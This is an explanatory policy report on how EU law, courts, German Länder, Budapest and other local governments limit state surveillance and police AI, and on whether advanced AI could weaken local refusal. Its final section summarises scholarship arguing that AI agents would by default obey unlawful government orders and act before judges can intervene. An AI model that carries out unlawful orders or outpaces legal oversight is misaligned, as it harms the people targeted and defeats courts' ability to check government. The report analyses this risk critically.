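In the United States, federal law can override state law, and only the Constitution ranks above the federal government. In the European Union, EU law also ranks above national governments and can forbid a ministry to run a surveillance system. Political scientists call this arrangement multilevel governance because EU, national, regional and local bodies have overlapping authority over the same matter.

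### Who decides what

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes laws. Both the elected European Parliament and the Council of the EU, which is made up of ministers from the 27 national governments, must usually approve them. National governments therefore help write the rules that bind them, though on most subjects a large enough majority can outvote the rest. A regulation, such as the AI Act, applies directly in every member state. A directive sets a result that each state must reach through its own laws.

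The Court of Justice in Luxembourg makes the final decision on what EU law means. National judges can send it questions while a case is in progress, and they must set aside any national law that conflicts with its answer. The Commission can sue a government in the same court through the infringement procedure. National authorities handle routine enforcement. Each country has a data protection authority and, under the AI Act, appoints market surveillance authorities to check AI systems.

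The Council of Europe is separate from the European Union and has 46 member states, including Britain and Turkey. Its European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg hears complaints from people who have exhausted their legal remedies at home. It can find a violation and award compensation, but it cannot strike down a national law, and a committee of governments supervises compliance. Its jurisdiction covers national security. In 2021, nearly eight years after campaigners complained, it found Britain's bulk interception of communications unlawful for lack of safeguards, though it accepted that states may intercept in bulk. A state can also leave the Council, as Russia had before the court ruled on Moscow's cameras in *Glukhin*.

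### Live face recognition by police

Remote biometric identification matches people at a distance, usually by face, against a database. The European Parliament wanted an outright ban on its live use in public but gave way in the final negotiations of December 2023, according to Biometric Update's *Real time remote biometrics banned in EU*.

Article 5 of the text published by the Council of the EU bans police from using live identification in publicly accessible places, including privately owned ones, with three exceptions. Police may use it to search for missing people and particular victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, or to act against a specific and imminent threat to life or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack. They may also use it to look for a suspect in a listed serious crime, such as murder or drug trafficking, if the crime carries a maximum sentence of at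 least four years in that country.

Each exception applies only in countries that have passed a law adopting it. Police there must also assess the system's effect on fundamental rights and register it. For each use, a judge or an independent authority must approve the purpose, period, area and people sought. In an emergency, police can start without approval and request it within 24 hours, but if it is refused they must stop and delete everything. They must also notify two national regulators, which report to the Commission each year.

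The ban is a minimum, so a country may adopt stricter rules or keep the ban complete by passing no law to allow exceptions. In *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the Future of Privacy Forum expects practice to vary considerably, since each country chooses its exceptions, its offences and the authority that approves requests. The German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, explains in *Prohibited practices* that the police rules rest on the treaty article about data protection. Because of older opt-outs from EU police cooperation, these rules do not bind Denmark and bind Ireland only in part.

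The design's weakness is that the judge, the regulators and the police all belong to the country whose government may want the surveillance. A company that breaks the ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. But Article 99 lets each country decide to what extent its regulators may fine public bodies, and sets no minimum.

### Searches of recorded footage

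A different rule, Article 26, applies when police record a crowd and search the footage afterwards. The European Commission reproduces the article on its *Article 26* page.

| | Live identification | Search of recordings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting point | Banned, with exceptions | Allowed, with conditions |
| Crimes that can justify it | Listed serious crimes | Any criminal offence |
| Approval | Before use, or a request within 24 hours if urgent | Before use, or a request within 48 hours |
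| Uses that need no approval | None | First identification of a possible suspect from facts linked to the offence |
| Applies from | February 2, 2025 | December 2, 2027 |

Article 26 forbids untargeted searches with no link to a crime, a threat or a missing person. Police also cannot avoid the ban on live use by adding a short delay, because the Act counts that as live use. But the Act does not define how long a short delay is, and police can still run a search the morning after a demonstration to identify everyone suspected of a minor offence there, which is usually soon enough for a government that wants to punish protesters.

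The date in the last column is new. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the "digital omnibus", a package to simplify its digital rules. The AI part, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), took effect on July 27, 2026. It kept the ban on live identification but delayed the rules for high-risk systems, including the one on recorded footage, from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027. Systems used by public authorities have until August 2, 2030 to comply if they were on the market before the new date and their design does not change significantly. The delay also covers AI for migration and border control, according to Biometric Update's *EU pushes AI Act deadlines for high-risk systems, including biometrics*.

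The regulation attributes the delay partly to missing technical standards and partly to the late creation of national authorities. Governments were slow to appoint the people who would supervise their police, and this helped give the police more time.

A 2016 EU directive fills some of the gap. It lets police process biometric data only when strictly necessary and, in most cases, only when a law authorizes it. But Verfassungsblog reported that by the time the AI Act passed, many countries, including Italy and the Netherlands, had simply copied that sentence into national law. The EU's data protection authorities do not accept a copied sentence as authorization.

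### The fight over phone records

Regulators have been able to enforce the live ban since August 2025, but the Future of Privacy Forum found in early 2026 that none had announced a case under any of the Act's bans. The dispute over data retention has run for more than a decade and is better evidence of how governments respond when EU law restrains them.

After the bombings in Madrid and London, a 2006 EU directive made phone and internet companies keep records of everyone's communications for six months to two years. The records showed who contacted whom, when and from where, but not what they said. The Court of Justice struck the directive down in 2014 and then reviewed national data-retention laws.

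| Ruling | What the Court rejected | What it allowed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014) | The EU directive, which covered everyone without any link to crime | Did not rule on national laws |
| *Tele2* (2016) | National laws that keep everyone's traffic and location records to fight crime | Targeted retention against serious crime |
| *La Quadrature du Net* (2020) | The claim that national security puts such laws beyond EU law | Keeping everyone's records for a limited time under a serious threat to national security; keeping all internet (IP) addresses to fight serious crime |
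| *La Quadrature du Net* (2024) | Storing IP addresses in a way that reveals people's private lives | Keeping all IP addresses to fight any crime, including illegal downloading |

Governments mostly tried to keep the records. When the Swedish company Tele2 stopped storing them after the 2014 ruling, the Swedish regulator ordered it to resume, which led to the second case. Britain, then an EU member, rushed a replacement law through Parliament within a week.

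The French government went furthest, asking the Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, to refuse to apply the 2020 ruling. The Council of State declined, but in April 2021 it found that the terrorist threat was serious enough to justify keeping everyone's records. The government has to reassess the threat regularly, and it has renewed the order year after year, so an exception for emergencies has become normal practice. The Council of State also let investigators of serious crime order companies to preserve data from those records, although the Court of Justice ruled in 2022, in an Irish murder case, that police may not use records kept for national security to fight crime.

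The same European case law led to a different result in Germany, mainly because of how national judges applied it. After a German court found in 2017 that the national law conflicted with *Tele2*, the regulator stopped enforcing that law, and companies no longer had to store the records.

One can read the sequence as a retreat, since the Court allowed more in 2024 than in 2016. It loosened its rules most for IP addresses, which mainly help identify who was behind an online act. Apart from the security exception that France uses, it has kept its basic rule for a decade on location records, which show where people go and whom they meet. Its 2020 ruling also allows automated analysis of everyone's traffic data only during a serious threat to national security, and requires a person to recheck each match before the authorities act on it. In a 2022 case about airline passenger records, the Court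 barred self-learning systems that change their own criteria without human review.

### The exclusion for national security

After governments lost the argument about national security in court, they raised it again when writing new laws. In 2021 they tried to add a broad exclusion to a planned communications privacy regulation that the Commission later abandoned. They succeeded with the AI Act, which does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, even if a private company does the work.

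The Act's exclusion for systems used "exclusively" for national security depends on how a system is used. A system that serves both the police and an intelligence service must still meet the Act's rules for its police work. An explanatory recital, reproduced by the consultancy DATUREX, adds that a system sold for law enforcement falls outside the Act when someone uses it for national security. An intelligence service could therefore run the same live face search that the Act forbids the police to run.

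The exclusion matters most where central power is greatest. National governments run the intelligence services and the army directly, while regions or cities often run the ordinary police. A national government also decides first what counts as a security threat, and much of the evidence is secret. A ruler who treats opponents as a danger to the state has a strong motive to call them a security threat, and few people can contest the claim.

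The legal scholar Plixavra Vogiatzoglou argues in *The AI Act National Security Exception* (Verfassungsblog, 2024) that the exclusion conflicts with the 2020 ruling. The Court had held that a state falls outside EU law only when it acts alone, without placing duties on private companies. The conflict is not certain, because the Court was interpreting an existing privacy law, and lawmakers may be free to give a new law a narrower scope.

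Her second point is stronger. Intelligence services rarely build AI alone, and if their data came from companies or the police, EU data protection law and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights still apply. The European Convention on Human Rights applies in any case. The Council of Europe's own AI convention, by contrast, contains the same exclusion and only restates governments' other human rights duties. The older laws do protect people, but more slowly, because someone has to learn of a secret system before challenging it.

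### When a government will not comply

The infringement procedure begins with a formal letter from the Commission, which the government usually has two months to answer. The Commission then sends a "reasoned opinion" with another deadline, usually also two months, after which it may go to the Court. The first judgment normally only declares that the country has broken EU law. If nothing changes, the Commission has to write again and return to the Court to ask for a fine, either as a lump sum or for each day of delay.

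Hungary's treatment of asylum seekers shows how long a determined government can hold out against EU law. The Commission sent its first letter in December 2015. The Court ruled against Hungary in December 2020, but Viktor Orbán's government left much of the asylum system in place. In June 2024, eight and a half years and two national elections after the first letter, the Court imposed a lump sum of €200 million plus €1 million a day. The daily penalty is €365 million a year, less than 0.2 percent of Hungary's economic output. When Hungary refused to pay, the Commission deducted the money from its EU funds.

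The Court can move faster if the Commission asks for an interim order. In July 2021 it ordered Poland to suspend a disciplinary chamber that critics saw as a means of controlling judges, and in October it added a penalty of €1 million a day. Poland abolished the chamber the next summer but did not fully comply, and the penalties grew to more than €500 million.

Withholding grants puts far more pressure on a government than fines do. In late 2022 the EU froze billions of euros meant for Hungary over concerns about corruption and the independence of its courts. Hungary changed its rules on judges, and in December 2023 the Commission unlocked about €10 billion, one day before a summit where EU leaders needed Hungary not to block a decision on Ukraine. The Commission has wide discretion over whom it pursues and when, and it has other business with every government it might sue.

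Suppose a government starts scanning the faces of protesters a year before an election. The two rounds of letters could take four months, and an ordinary judgment would almost certainly come after the vote. Hungary's 2025 law on face recognition at banned gatherings raised roughly this problem. An interim order could arrive in time, but only if the Commission acted quickly.

People can also challenge a government without the Commission. A campaign group, a phone company and two members of the British Parliament each sued in their national courts, and judges there referred questions to the EU's Court of Justice in Luxembourg. Those cases led to the main data retention rulings. An answer takes about a year and a half on average, and a national judge can sometimes suspend the measure in the meantime. This route depends on independent national judges, since the EU has no officers who can enter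 a ministry and switch off a system. A government that controls its courts can block this route and then wait out the Commission's slower procedure.

### The EU's own databases

Critics object that the EU itself centralizes power. It runs shared databases of wanted people, visa applicants and asylum seekers, and since October 2025 another database has recorded the faces and fingerprints of non-EU visitors at the external border. Under two 2019 regulations, officers will be able to search several such databases at once through a single portal, and a matching service will compare faces and fingerprints across them. The service's builders planned for it to handle data on more than 400 million people. The European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU's internal privacy watchdog, warned in 2018 that linking the systems would be a "point of no return". A 2024 law also lets national police forces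 search each other's facial images through a central router. AI components of the EU's large border and justice databases have until the end of 2030 to comply with the AI Act, later than most other systems.

Defenders of interoperability reply that countries without border checks between them need shared records at their external border, and that linking files exposes people who use several identities. Access is also limited. Police investigating terrorism or serious crime first learn only that a database holds something about a person, and must then apply to see it. The EU's police agency, Europol, cannot arrest anyone. The Supervisor can fine EU bodies up to €1.5 million for using a banned AI practice, and the Court struck down one of the EU's own surveillance laws in 2014.

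Those safeguards have failed at least once. In January 2022 the Supervisor ordered Europol to delete large stores of data on people with no established link to crime. Within six months, Parliament and the national governments had changed the law to let Europol keep much of that data. Most of the records in the databases are also of foreigners, who cannot vote against the people who run the databases.

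EU law also has no equivalent of the anticommandeering rule. The EU employs few officials and routinely orders national authorities to carry out its laws, including by supplying data. Sweden was slow to enact the 2006 data retention directive, partly because of privacy concerns. In 2013 the Court of Justice fined Sweden €3 million for the delay, less than a year before striking the directive down.

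## Regions and cities against national surveillance in Europe

EU member states organize their police differently. Most German police officers work for a Land (federal state), while Hungarian police answer to the national government. A Land can therefore withhold officers and records from a national surveillance system, or build its own system. Budapest's city government had neither option when it defied the national government in 2025.

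### Why the Länder run the police

The Nazis took the police away from the Länder, and in 1936 Hitler put every force in the country under Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS. After the war the Allied occupiers broke up this national force. In April 1949, as German politicians were finishing the Basic Law, the Allied military governors told them which police powers the new federal government could have. It could guard borders, collect police information and coordinate some investigations, but it could not command the Länder's police. It could also run an office to gather intelligence on subversion, as long as the office had no police powers. Most of the Germans drafting the constitution wanted strong Länder too.

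Germany's Basic Law leaves to the Länder whatever it does not assign to the federation, so each of the sixteen has its own law on how police may prevent crime and danger. The two main federal forces are the Federal Police, which guard borders, railways and airports, and the Federal Criminal Police Office (BKA), which coordinates investigations. A 2006 constitutional amendment allowed federal law to give the BKA its own powers to prevent international terrorism, and it has had them since 2009. Laws based on that amendment need the consent of the Bundesrat, where the Länder vote. Criminal procedure, which governs the investigation of past crimes, is federal law even when the Länder's police apply it.

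### Hesse and the Constitutional Court

In 2017, according to Blätter, Hesse tested software from Palantir, an American company that also supplies ICE. Hesse was the first Land to buy Gotham, Palantir's program for combining police records, and only afterwards passed a law authorizing its use (Bäuerle 2026, *Neues Spiel, neues Glück*). That law dates from 2018, and Hamburg passed a similar one in 2019. Police in Hesse came to use their platform, hessenDATA, thousands of times a year, while Hamburg's police had not used theirs when both laws reached the Constitutional Court.

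On February 16, 2023, the Federal Constitutional Court found the main provision of each law unconstitutional. Its summary, *Legislation in Hesse and Hamburg regarding automated data analysis* (2023), explains that Germans have a constitutional right to control information about themselves, and that police interfere with it when they collect data. Analysing the data is a further interference, because software can draw new conclusions from old records and come close to producing a full profile of a person. The Court accepted that police may need such software to find signs of a coming attack in large volumes of data, but it required stronger grounds for more intrusive analysis.

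| How intrusive the analysis is | What the law must require |
| --- | --- |
| Severe, for example unlimited data and any method | An identifiable danger to life, limb, liberty or something equally weighty |
| Less severe | An identifiable danger to an interest of considerable weight, or a lower threshold if the interest is especially weighty |
| Reveals no more than officers could realistically find by hand, only faster | Respect for the purposes for which police collected the data may be enough |

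To show an identifiable danger, police need facts that point to a particular kind of event and to the people who may be involved, not just a general risk of crime.

The two laws fell into the top row because they set almost no limits on data or methods. Police could analyze data on witnesses and other people suspected of nothing, use self-learning systems, and have software predict who was dangerous. No software could yet do all of this, but the Court judges a law by what it permits. Despite this reach, both laws allowed analysis as a precaution against future crime, without any identifiable danger. The Court voided Hamburg's provision at once. It let Hesse keep using its own until the end of September 2023, but only with written reasons in each case and without data from phone taps, undercover officers or similar sources.

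The table's last row matters for enforcement capacity because the Court considers how much police learn about each person, so it treats a faster search as no worse than a slow one. A government that runs an ordinary search on a hundred thousand people instead of a hundred may gain a great deal of power without learning anything more about each person.

### More Länder follow

The judgment set out the requirements for a valid law, and many legislators then wrote one. On the day of the ruling, Bavaria's interior minister announced that his Land would create a legal basis for its own Palantir platform, VeRA (Euro Security's *Herrmann* (2023)). Baden-Württemberg and North Rhine-Westphalia changed their police laws in November 2025 to allow or expand the use of Palantir (Verfassungsblog's *Patchwork Policing* (2025)). Bäuerle notes that in nearly three dozen earlier decisions on security agencies'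 data, the Court had also required changes to the law without forbidding the tool in question.

Baden-Württemberg, like Hesse, bought Palantir's software before it had a law authorizing its use. The police signed a contract worth about €25 million in March 2025 because the price would otherwise have doubled, and the contract has no exit clause, according to heise online's *Baden-Württemberg decides on the use of Palantir*. Work on the law had already begun, according to the Landtag, the state parliament, but rejecting the law in November would still have wasted the money.

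Together these four Länder have nearly 60 percent of Germany's population. *KI für alle* (Jennissen 2026), a critical survey of the new police laws, finds that governing coalitions everywhere except in Saarland, Bremen and Mecklenburg-Vorpommern broadly agree on expanding police use of AI. Hesse has again gone furthest. Since July 2025 its police have run live face recognition in the district around Frankfurt's main station, which about 500,000 people use every day. Jennissen knows of a single hit, a teenager who had not returned to a psychiatric hospital.

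Police union leaders defend data analysis on practical grounds. About 1,700 officers in North Rhine-Westphalia had access to the platform, and the head of a police union there said that investigators could not do the same work by hand, "not even remotely", according to Kölner Stadt-Anzeiger's *NRW entscheidet sich gegen die Abhängigkeit von Palantir*. Dirk Peglow, who leads a detectives' union, complained that without such systems his colleagues fight criminal networks with twenty-year-old methods. He urged every Land to pass a law that meets the Court's conditions.

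It is disputed whether the new laws meet these requirements. *Die Analyse vergisst nichts* (Bergemann and Kinz, 2026) points out that legislators could make analysis much less intrusive by excluding some records, but have hardly done so. *Verfassungswidrige Superdatenbank* (Botta, 2026) argues that the laws fail the requirements even before anyone runs a search, because police pool records on victims and witnesses indefinitely. North Rhine-Westphalia's data protection commissioner also doubts that its law is constitutional, and says legislators ignored her objections (Dr. Web, *Palantir in fünf Bundesländern*, 2026). The civil liberties group GFF (2025) has challenged Bavaria's law, and Bäuerle counts constitutional complaints against two of the new laws so far. The Court has not ruled on either.

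In November 2026 North Rhine-Westphalia replaced Palantir with Celonis, a Munich company, under a contract of up to seven years. Politicians had worried about relying on an American firm whose co-founder, Peter Thiel, has supported Donald Trump. But the state's interior minister said he would not take the technology away from his officers, according to taz's *NRW-Polizei setzt auf deutsche Software*. Changing supplier reduces Washington's potential hold over German police but does nothing to protect a witness whose name is in the database. Bavaria is staying with Palantir for now, under a contract that runs until April 2027 and can be extended by a year up to four times (Abendzeitung's *NRW setzt auf Münchner Polizei-Software*).

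### The federal plan

When Bavaria signed with Palantir in 2022, it negotiated a framework contract that other Länder (states) and the federal police forces could join without holding their own tenders. One state's purchase thus made a national system easier to adopt. The federal interior minister, Nancy Faeser, decided in 2023 not to use the contract. In 2024 the Bundestag, the national parliament, considered a motion to reverse her decision. According to an expert statement it received, neither the Federal Criminal Police Office (BKA) nor the Federal Police had any legal basis for using the software. The coalition then in power could not agree on a law to provide one, according to the civil rights group Humanistische Union.

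In March 2025 the Bundesrat, which represents the Länder, called for analysis software for police nationwide rather than defending the Länder's powers. Basic Thinking (2025), a technology site hostile to Palantir, reported this as a demand for Palantir's own software. The federal interior ministry objected.

The next federal government adopted bills in April 2026 that would let police link their databases and search them with AI. Police could also compare suspects' faces with pictures on the internet and, in some cases, send that work to companies outside the EU if a judge agrees (taz's *Kabinett macht Weg frei für KI-Fahndung*). For criminal investigations, the suspected offence would have to be serious. An officer would have to start each analysis manually, and police could not connect the platform directly to non-police registers (Bundestag's *Geteiltes Echo zur Stärkung digitaler Ermittlungsbefugnisse*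 (2026)). The rules for criminal investigations belong to criminal procedure, so they would also cover Land police. Bremen could still decline to buy the software, but its parliament could no longer withhold the legal power to use it.

The Bundesrat mostly criticized the package for doing too little. It considered the wording on data analysis too narrow and asked whether the domestic intelligence service needed matching powers. The federal government refused to extend that bill to the intelligence services. Experts at a parliamentary hearing on September 21 called the bills unconstitutional (Köver, 2026, *Sachverständige halten Gesetzentwürfe für verfassungswidrig*). On October 20 the Bundestag's *Befugnisse zur automatisierten Datenanalyse* (2026) still described the analysis powers as planned, and they do not appear to have become law by early December. The justice minister has ruled out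 Palantir as a supplier for federal agencies, but the interior ministry is still considering it (taz, *Das Prinzip wird sich durchsetzen*).

Other federal powers have expanded faster. A law allowing the Federal Police to use live face recognition passed on September 25, after a mishap in the July vote, and this time the Bundesrat consented (Rhein-Zeitung's *Neue Befugnisse für Bundespolizei*, 2026). The Federal Police will use it mainly on long-distance transport, about a year after Hesse began using it in Frankfurt. In November the Bundestag also let the intelligence services analyse large datasets with AI and, under narrow conditions, secretly enter homes. Critics say this ends the post-war separation of police from intelligence. The services still may not use the Federal Police's cameras or its live face recognition (Berliner Zeitung's *Geheimdienste dürfen künftig hacken, Daten mit KI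 auswerten und Wohnungen betreten*).

### Slower nationally, faster locally

Nine years after Hesse's first test, Germany still has no national platform of this kind. In its own bill, the federal government complains that police data remains partly scattered among unconnected files. Divided control of the police clearly contributed to the delay, since a minister in Berlin could not install one program in every station. But the coalition's disagreement would also have delayed a law in a unitary state, and a constitutional court can strike down a national law as easily as a Land's. Federalism mainly affected the order of events, letting the Court examine two Land laws, one of them unused, before a national system existed that would have been expensive to dismantle.

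The same division let Hesse start using the software without persuading anyone else. If the federal government had made the decision, the coalition that could not agree on a law might have kept the software out of the whole country until at least 2025. Other Länder could cite Hesse's experience, and the federal government can now cite theirs. The arrangement has protected residents of Bremen for some years longer, but it probably exposed residents of Frankfurt to the software some years sooner.

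### Budapest's banned march

In March 2025 Hungarian Prime Minister Viktor Orbán's party passed a law that banned LGBTQ+ Pride events in the name of protecting children. The law also let police use face recognition for petty offences, including attending a banned march, which could bring a fine of up to 200,000 forints (about €500). Police could film the march and identify people later instead of scanning faces live, which the EU's AI Act restricts.

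Budapest's mayor, Gergely Karácsony, an opponent of Orbán, tried to get around the ban by making the march a municipal event, which he argued needed no permit. The police decided the new law still covered it and banned it again, according to Newsit's *Η αστυνομία στοχοποιεί τον δήμαρχο της Βουδαπέστης μετά το απαγορευμένο Pride*. The march went ahead on June 28. Organizers put attendance at about 300,000, the most for any Pride in Hungary's history (The Independent's *Budapest's liberal mayor charged for organizing banned Pride event*). Other reports give a figure of more than 200,000.

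The police announced in July that they would not penalize participants, saying that conflicting claims about whether the march was legal had left people unsure. The city's sponsorship had contributed to that uncertainty. The size of the crowd also protected marchers, though probably more by making penalties politically risky than by making them impractical to process. If software had identified 200,000 marchers and officers had spent ten minutes checking each match, the checks would have taken about 33,000 hours, or roughly a year for 20 officers. Appeals would have added to that, but a government willing to accept the public anger could have found the staff.

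Karácsony had less protection. Prosecutors charged him on January 28, 2026 (Deutschlandfunk, *Budapests Bürgermeister wegen Pride-Marsch angeklagt*, 2026) and recommended a fine without a trial. He did not dispute their account of what he had done.

Budapest had little leverage over the national government. Hungary's police are a national force, so Karácsony could not order them to leave the cameras off. Orbán's party had the two-thirds majority needed to rewrite the rules on local government, and after 2010 it had moved schools and hospitals from local to central control. Budapest raises a good deal of money through a local business tax, but the government takes part of it through a "solidarity contribution" from richer municipalities. The city's contribution rose from about 5 billion forints in 2018 to about 89 billion in 2025, and the city and the government fought over it in court while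 Budapest struggled to pay its staff and suppliers.

Orbán lost the national election in April 2026. The same month, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that Hungary's anti-LGBTQ+ legislation violated EU law. Prosecutors dropped the case against Karácsony on June 4, explaining that after the ruling his conduct was no longer a crime (Daily Maverick, *Hungarian prosecutors drop charges against Budapest mayor for organising Pride march* (2026)). The new prime minister, Péter Magyar, had taken no steps by then to repeal the laws (Ellerton, *Charges Dropped Against Budapest Mayor Over 2025 Pride Parade* (2026)). Budapest had made one use of the face-recognition law politically damaging, but the charges ended because of the European court's ruling and perhaps also the national election.

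### Trento and the Swiss cities

A national regulator restrained a local government in the northern Italian city of Trento. The city had joined EU-funded research projects that tested AI to detect threats in public places. It supplied video from street cameras and sound from microphones, and one project also analysed hostile social media messages about places of worship. In January 2024 Italy's data protection authority fined Trento €50,000 and ordered it to delete the data. The authority found that the city had no adequate legal basis for the work, had not anonymized the data properly, and had shared it with outside partners.

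The authority's fine was small, but its deletion order went further than anything a Hungarian city could have imposed on the police. In 2021, it had told Italy's interior ministry that a planned live face-recognition system for the national police lacked a legal basis. It could restrain both levels of government because it was independent of both.

Switzerland's cantons, like the German Länder, run most of the country's policing. In the early 2020s the city parliaments of Zurich and St. Gallen voted for bans on automatic face recognition in public places. These bans apply to the cities' own authorities, and the city of St. Gallen cannot stop the cantonal police, who have used face-recognition software in criminal investigations. Federal police have also planned to add face comparison to the national fingerprint database, which cantonal forces use.

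### Comparing the cases

Three features might explain why some local governments limit national surveillance better than others: constitutional protection of their powers, their own revenue, and control of the police.

| Government | Constitutional protection | Own revenue | Control of police | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| German Länder | Strong | Guaranteed share of national taxes | Most of it | Slower national system, powerful Land systems |
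| Budapest | Weak | Own taxes, but the centre takes part | None | March went ahead, national powers remained |
| Trento | Moderate | Limited | Municipal police only | National regulator stopped the city's project |
| Swiss cantons | Strong | Own income taxes | Most of it | City bans alongside cantonal face searches |

Control of the police fits the outcomes best. In Germany, it determined who could install software in police stations. Budapest did not control its police, so it could only lend its name to the march. Revenue explains less. More money would have made Budapest harder to punish, but it would not have given Karácsony any say over the cameras. Constitutional protection probably matters mostly because it stops the central government from taking over the police, as Hitler's government did.

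The comparison can't separate the effect of constitutional protection from the effect of a region having its own police, because the Länder and the cantons have both and Budapest had neither. Showing which one matters would require following a region that has only one of them over time. The result in Hungary also depended heavily on the European court, and the result in Italy on the data protection authority, neither of which is in the table.

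Germany also shows that regional governments with the same control over their police can use it differently. All sixteen Länder have the same constitutional protection and run their own forces, yet Hesse bought Palantir's software and Bremen has held back. The centre-left Social Democrats led the governments of all three Länder that Jennissen lists as exceptions, but they also led the government of Hamburg, which passed one of the two laws that the Court rejected.

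## Could advanced AI make local refusal irrelevant?

German Länder and American states can slow a national surveillance program partly because they employ police officers whom the central government needs. Advanced AI could weaken that leverage. The argument is that central governments respect limits partly because they lack the staff to overstep them, but AI can do much of the work those staff would have done, and AI systems obey whoever runs them. A state that withheld its employees would then no longer limit what the central government could do.

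Legal scholars have made the points about staffing, ability and obedience, but they were writing about the American presidency. The conclusion about states is an inference from their work.

### The argument about the presidency

In *The Unitary Artificial Executive* (2025), law professor Alan Rozenshtein argues that the real constraint on presidents "has always been practical, not constitutional." He describes five ways AI could remove it. Constant AI-enabled attacks on power grids and banks could justify emergency powers that never lapse. Automated surveillance could let agencies act on every violation of the law. Government messages tailored to each citizen could drown out critics. In national security, secrecy combined with opaque software could keep Congress and the courts from judging what the executive had done. Finally, a model trained on the president's speeches, orders and posts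 could check every official's memo against the president's wishes.

The point about enforcement is most relevant to the states. Congress wrote many harsh penalties expecting officials to pursue only serious cases. Because agencies have limited resources, courts rarely review decisions not to prosecute. Rozenshtein imagines a Homeland Security system that finds everyone who has overstayed a visa and starts a case against each one. The law would become much harsher without Congress changing it. A president might even claim that the constitutional duty to execute the laws requires enforcing them this way.

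In *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter (2026) focus on whether AI agents would obey unlawful orders. A human official may refuse such an order, fear prosecution under the next president, or tell a reporter. An AI agent would by default do none of these things, and it could carry out the order before a judge had time to stop it. They call AI as currently developed "a centralizing technology" because a government can control data centres and software more easily than millions of workers.

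Neither work examines states as a check on the president. Rozenshtein looks to Congress, the courts, inspectors general and the civil service. O'Keefe and his co-authors mention states only when they ask whether people need better ways to sue over a state's own misuse of AI.

Their argument applies to states in one respect. A civil servant who stalls and a county jail that declines to call ICE both withhold labour from the president, and software can replace some of that labour. But the civil servant works in the president's branch, while the state owns the jail and answers to its own voters, so replacing the jailer's work would not give the president control of the jail.

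In *The Inevitable Presidential AI Model*, the army lawyer Jason DiNapoli (2026) expects presidents to gain more from AI that sends information up to them than from AI that sends their preferences down. If he is right, state records matter more than state staff, because the president's model would have only the data on a state's residents that federal agencies had collected, bought or obtained from the states.

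### How much work local officers do

Federal agencies had 133,798 full-time officers with power to make arrests or carry firearms in fiscal year 2023 (Lopez-Jauffret and Goodison, 2026, *Federal Law Enforcement Officers, 2023*). State and local agencies had 788,000 sworn officers in 2018 (Gardner and Scott, 2022, *Census of State and Local Law Enforcement Agencies, 2018*). To replace all the state and local officers, each federal officer would have to do the work of nearly six of them as well as their own. Only 9 percent of federal officers, about 12,000, mainly patrol or answer calls.

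However, no state is proposing to stop policing. Noncooperating states withdraw their help with federal tasks, so immigration arrests are a better measure of what the federal government would lose. *One Year of Immigration Enforcement Under the Second Trump Administration* (Blair and Hausman, 2026) reports that ICE was making close to 1,000 arrests a day in early 2026. Of arrests up to mid-October 2025, 48 percent took place in local jails and other lockups, according to an analysis reported by Davis Vanguard (2025).

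Tom Homan, who took over the Minneapolis operation, said in February 2026 that collecting a prisoner from a jail requires one or two officers, while arresting the same person in the community requires "eight or 10" (Rev's *Homan News Conference in Minneapolis*). In January he had compared one officer in a jail with 15 outside, counting both the arrest team and a security team (Rev's *Tom Homan Press Conference*).

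The table applies his figures to 1,000 arrests a day, 480 of them in jails, on the assumption that each officer takes part in one arrest a day.

| Officers per arrest | Needed now | If half the jail handovers stop | If all of them stop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 in a jail, 9 outside | 5,400 | 7,200 (+33%) | 9,000 (+67%) |
| 1 in a jail, 15 outside | 8,280 | 11,640 (+41%) | 15,000 (+81%) |

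If every jail stopped cooperating, each officer would have to do between 67 and 81 percent more fieldwork to keep arrests at the same level. If ICE had only the 5,400 officers in the first row and they could not take on more fieldwork, arrests would fall from 1,000 to 600 a day.

Homan was defending his operation, so he had reason to stress the contrast. On the other hand, some arrests outside jails happen at immigration courts and ICE check-ins, where a small team is enough, and counting those separately would make the loss of the jails look worse. The calculation also assumes that officers find everyone they look for.

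### What software can take over

AI can already do much of an immigration officer's desk work, which includes finding addresses, checking files and writing reports. But it cannot guard the back door during an arrest, drive a prisoner to a detention centre or open a locked jail.

Even so, AI could offset much of the help lost from local jails by doing officers' desk work, without making any arrests. Suppose officers now spend 40 percent of their hours at a desk. ICE then needs 9,000 officers to put 5,400 officers' worth of time into the field. If software did all the desk work, those 9,000 could spend their whole day in the field, which is what the table requires when every jail stops cooperating. Under Homan's higher estimate, the desk share would have to be about 45 percent for software to make up the full loss. Officers may not spend that much time at desks, and someone would have to check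 the software's results.

Detention is harder to automate. Blair and Hausman found that the number of people ICE held at one time after arresting them inside the country rose from about 14,000 in late 2024 to about 57,000 in January 2026. At 1,000 arrests a day, the January figure implies an average stay of about 57 days. Doubling arrests would require about 114,000 beds unless stays became shorter. Congress has provided $45 billion for detention, and the administration has said it will be able to hold up to 100,000 people at a time (Michigan Public (2026)).

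Much of the recent increase came from beds that emptied as border arrests fell, and ICE can fill those only once. AI could help by speeding up deportation cases. Immigration judges work for the Justice Department, so an administration could automate parts of their job more easily than it could automate the work of an independent court.

### Is a shortage of staff what holds the centre back?

ICE's recent history partly supports the idea. For two decades it mostly collected people from jails and prisons and made few arrests elsewhere. After the administration dropped earlier enforcement priorities and gave ICE more money and officers, arrests outside jails rose elevenfold.

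However, the government did this mainly by finding more people, not by replacing them with software. ICE itself hired many new officers. But NOTUS's *New Federal Workforce Database Contradicts Noem's Claim of 12,000 New ICE Agents* reported that federal personnel records showed thousands fewer hires than Homeland Security had claimed.

Willing sheriffs and police chiefs supplied more officers. The number of 287(g) agreements, which deputize local officers for immigration enforcement, rose from 135 in January 2025 to 1,372 a year later, according to the advocacy group FWD.us (2026). Latin Times gives an estimate of 13,800 to 15,800 deputized officers, more than the 12,318 officers ICE had in 2023. ICE has paid or promised local agencies $257 million for this help, and some receive over $40,000 per participating officer (Axios' *Trump's deportation push is rewiring U.S. policing, ACLU report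 says* (2026)).

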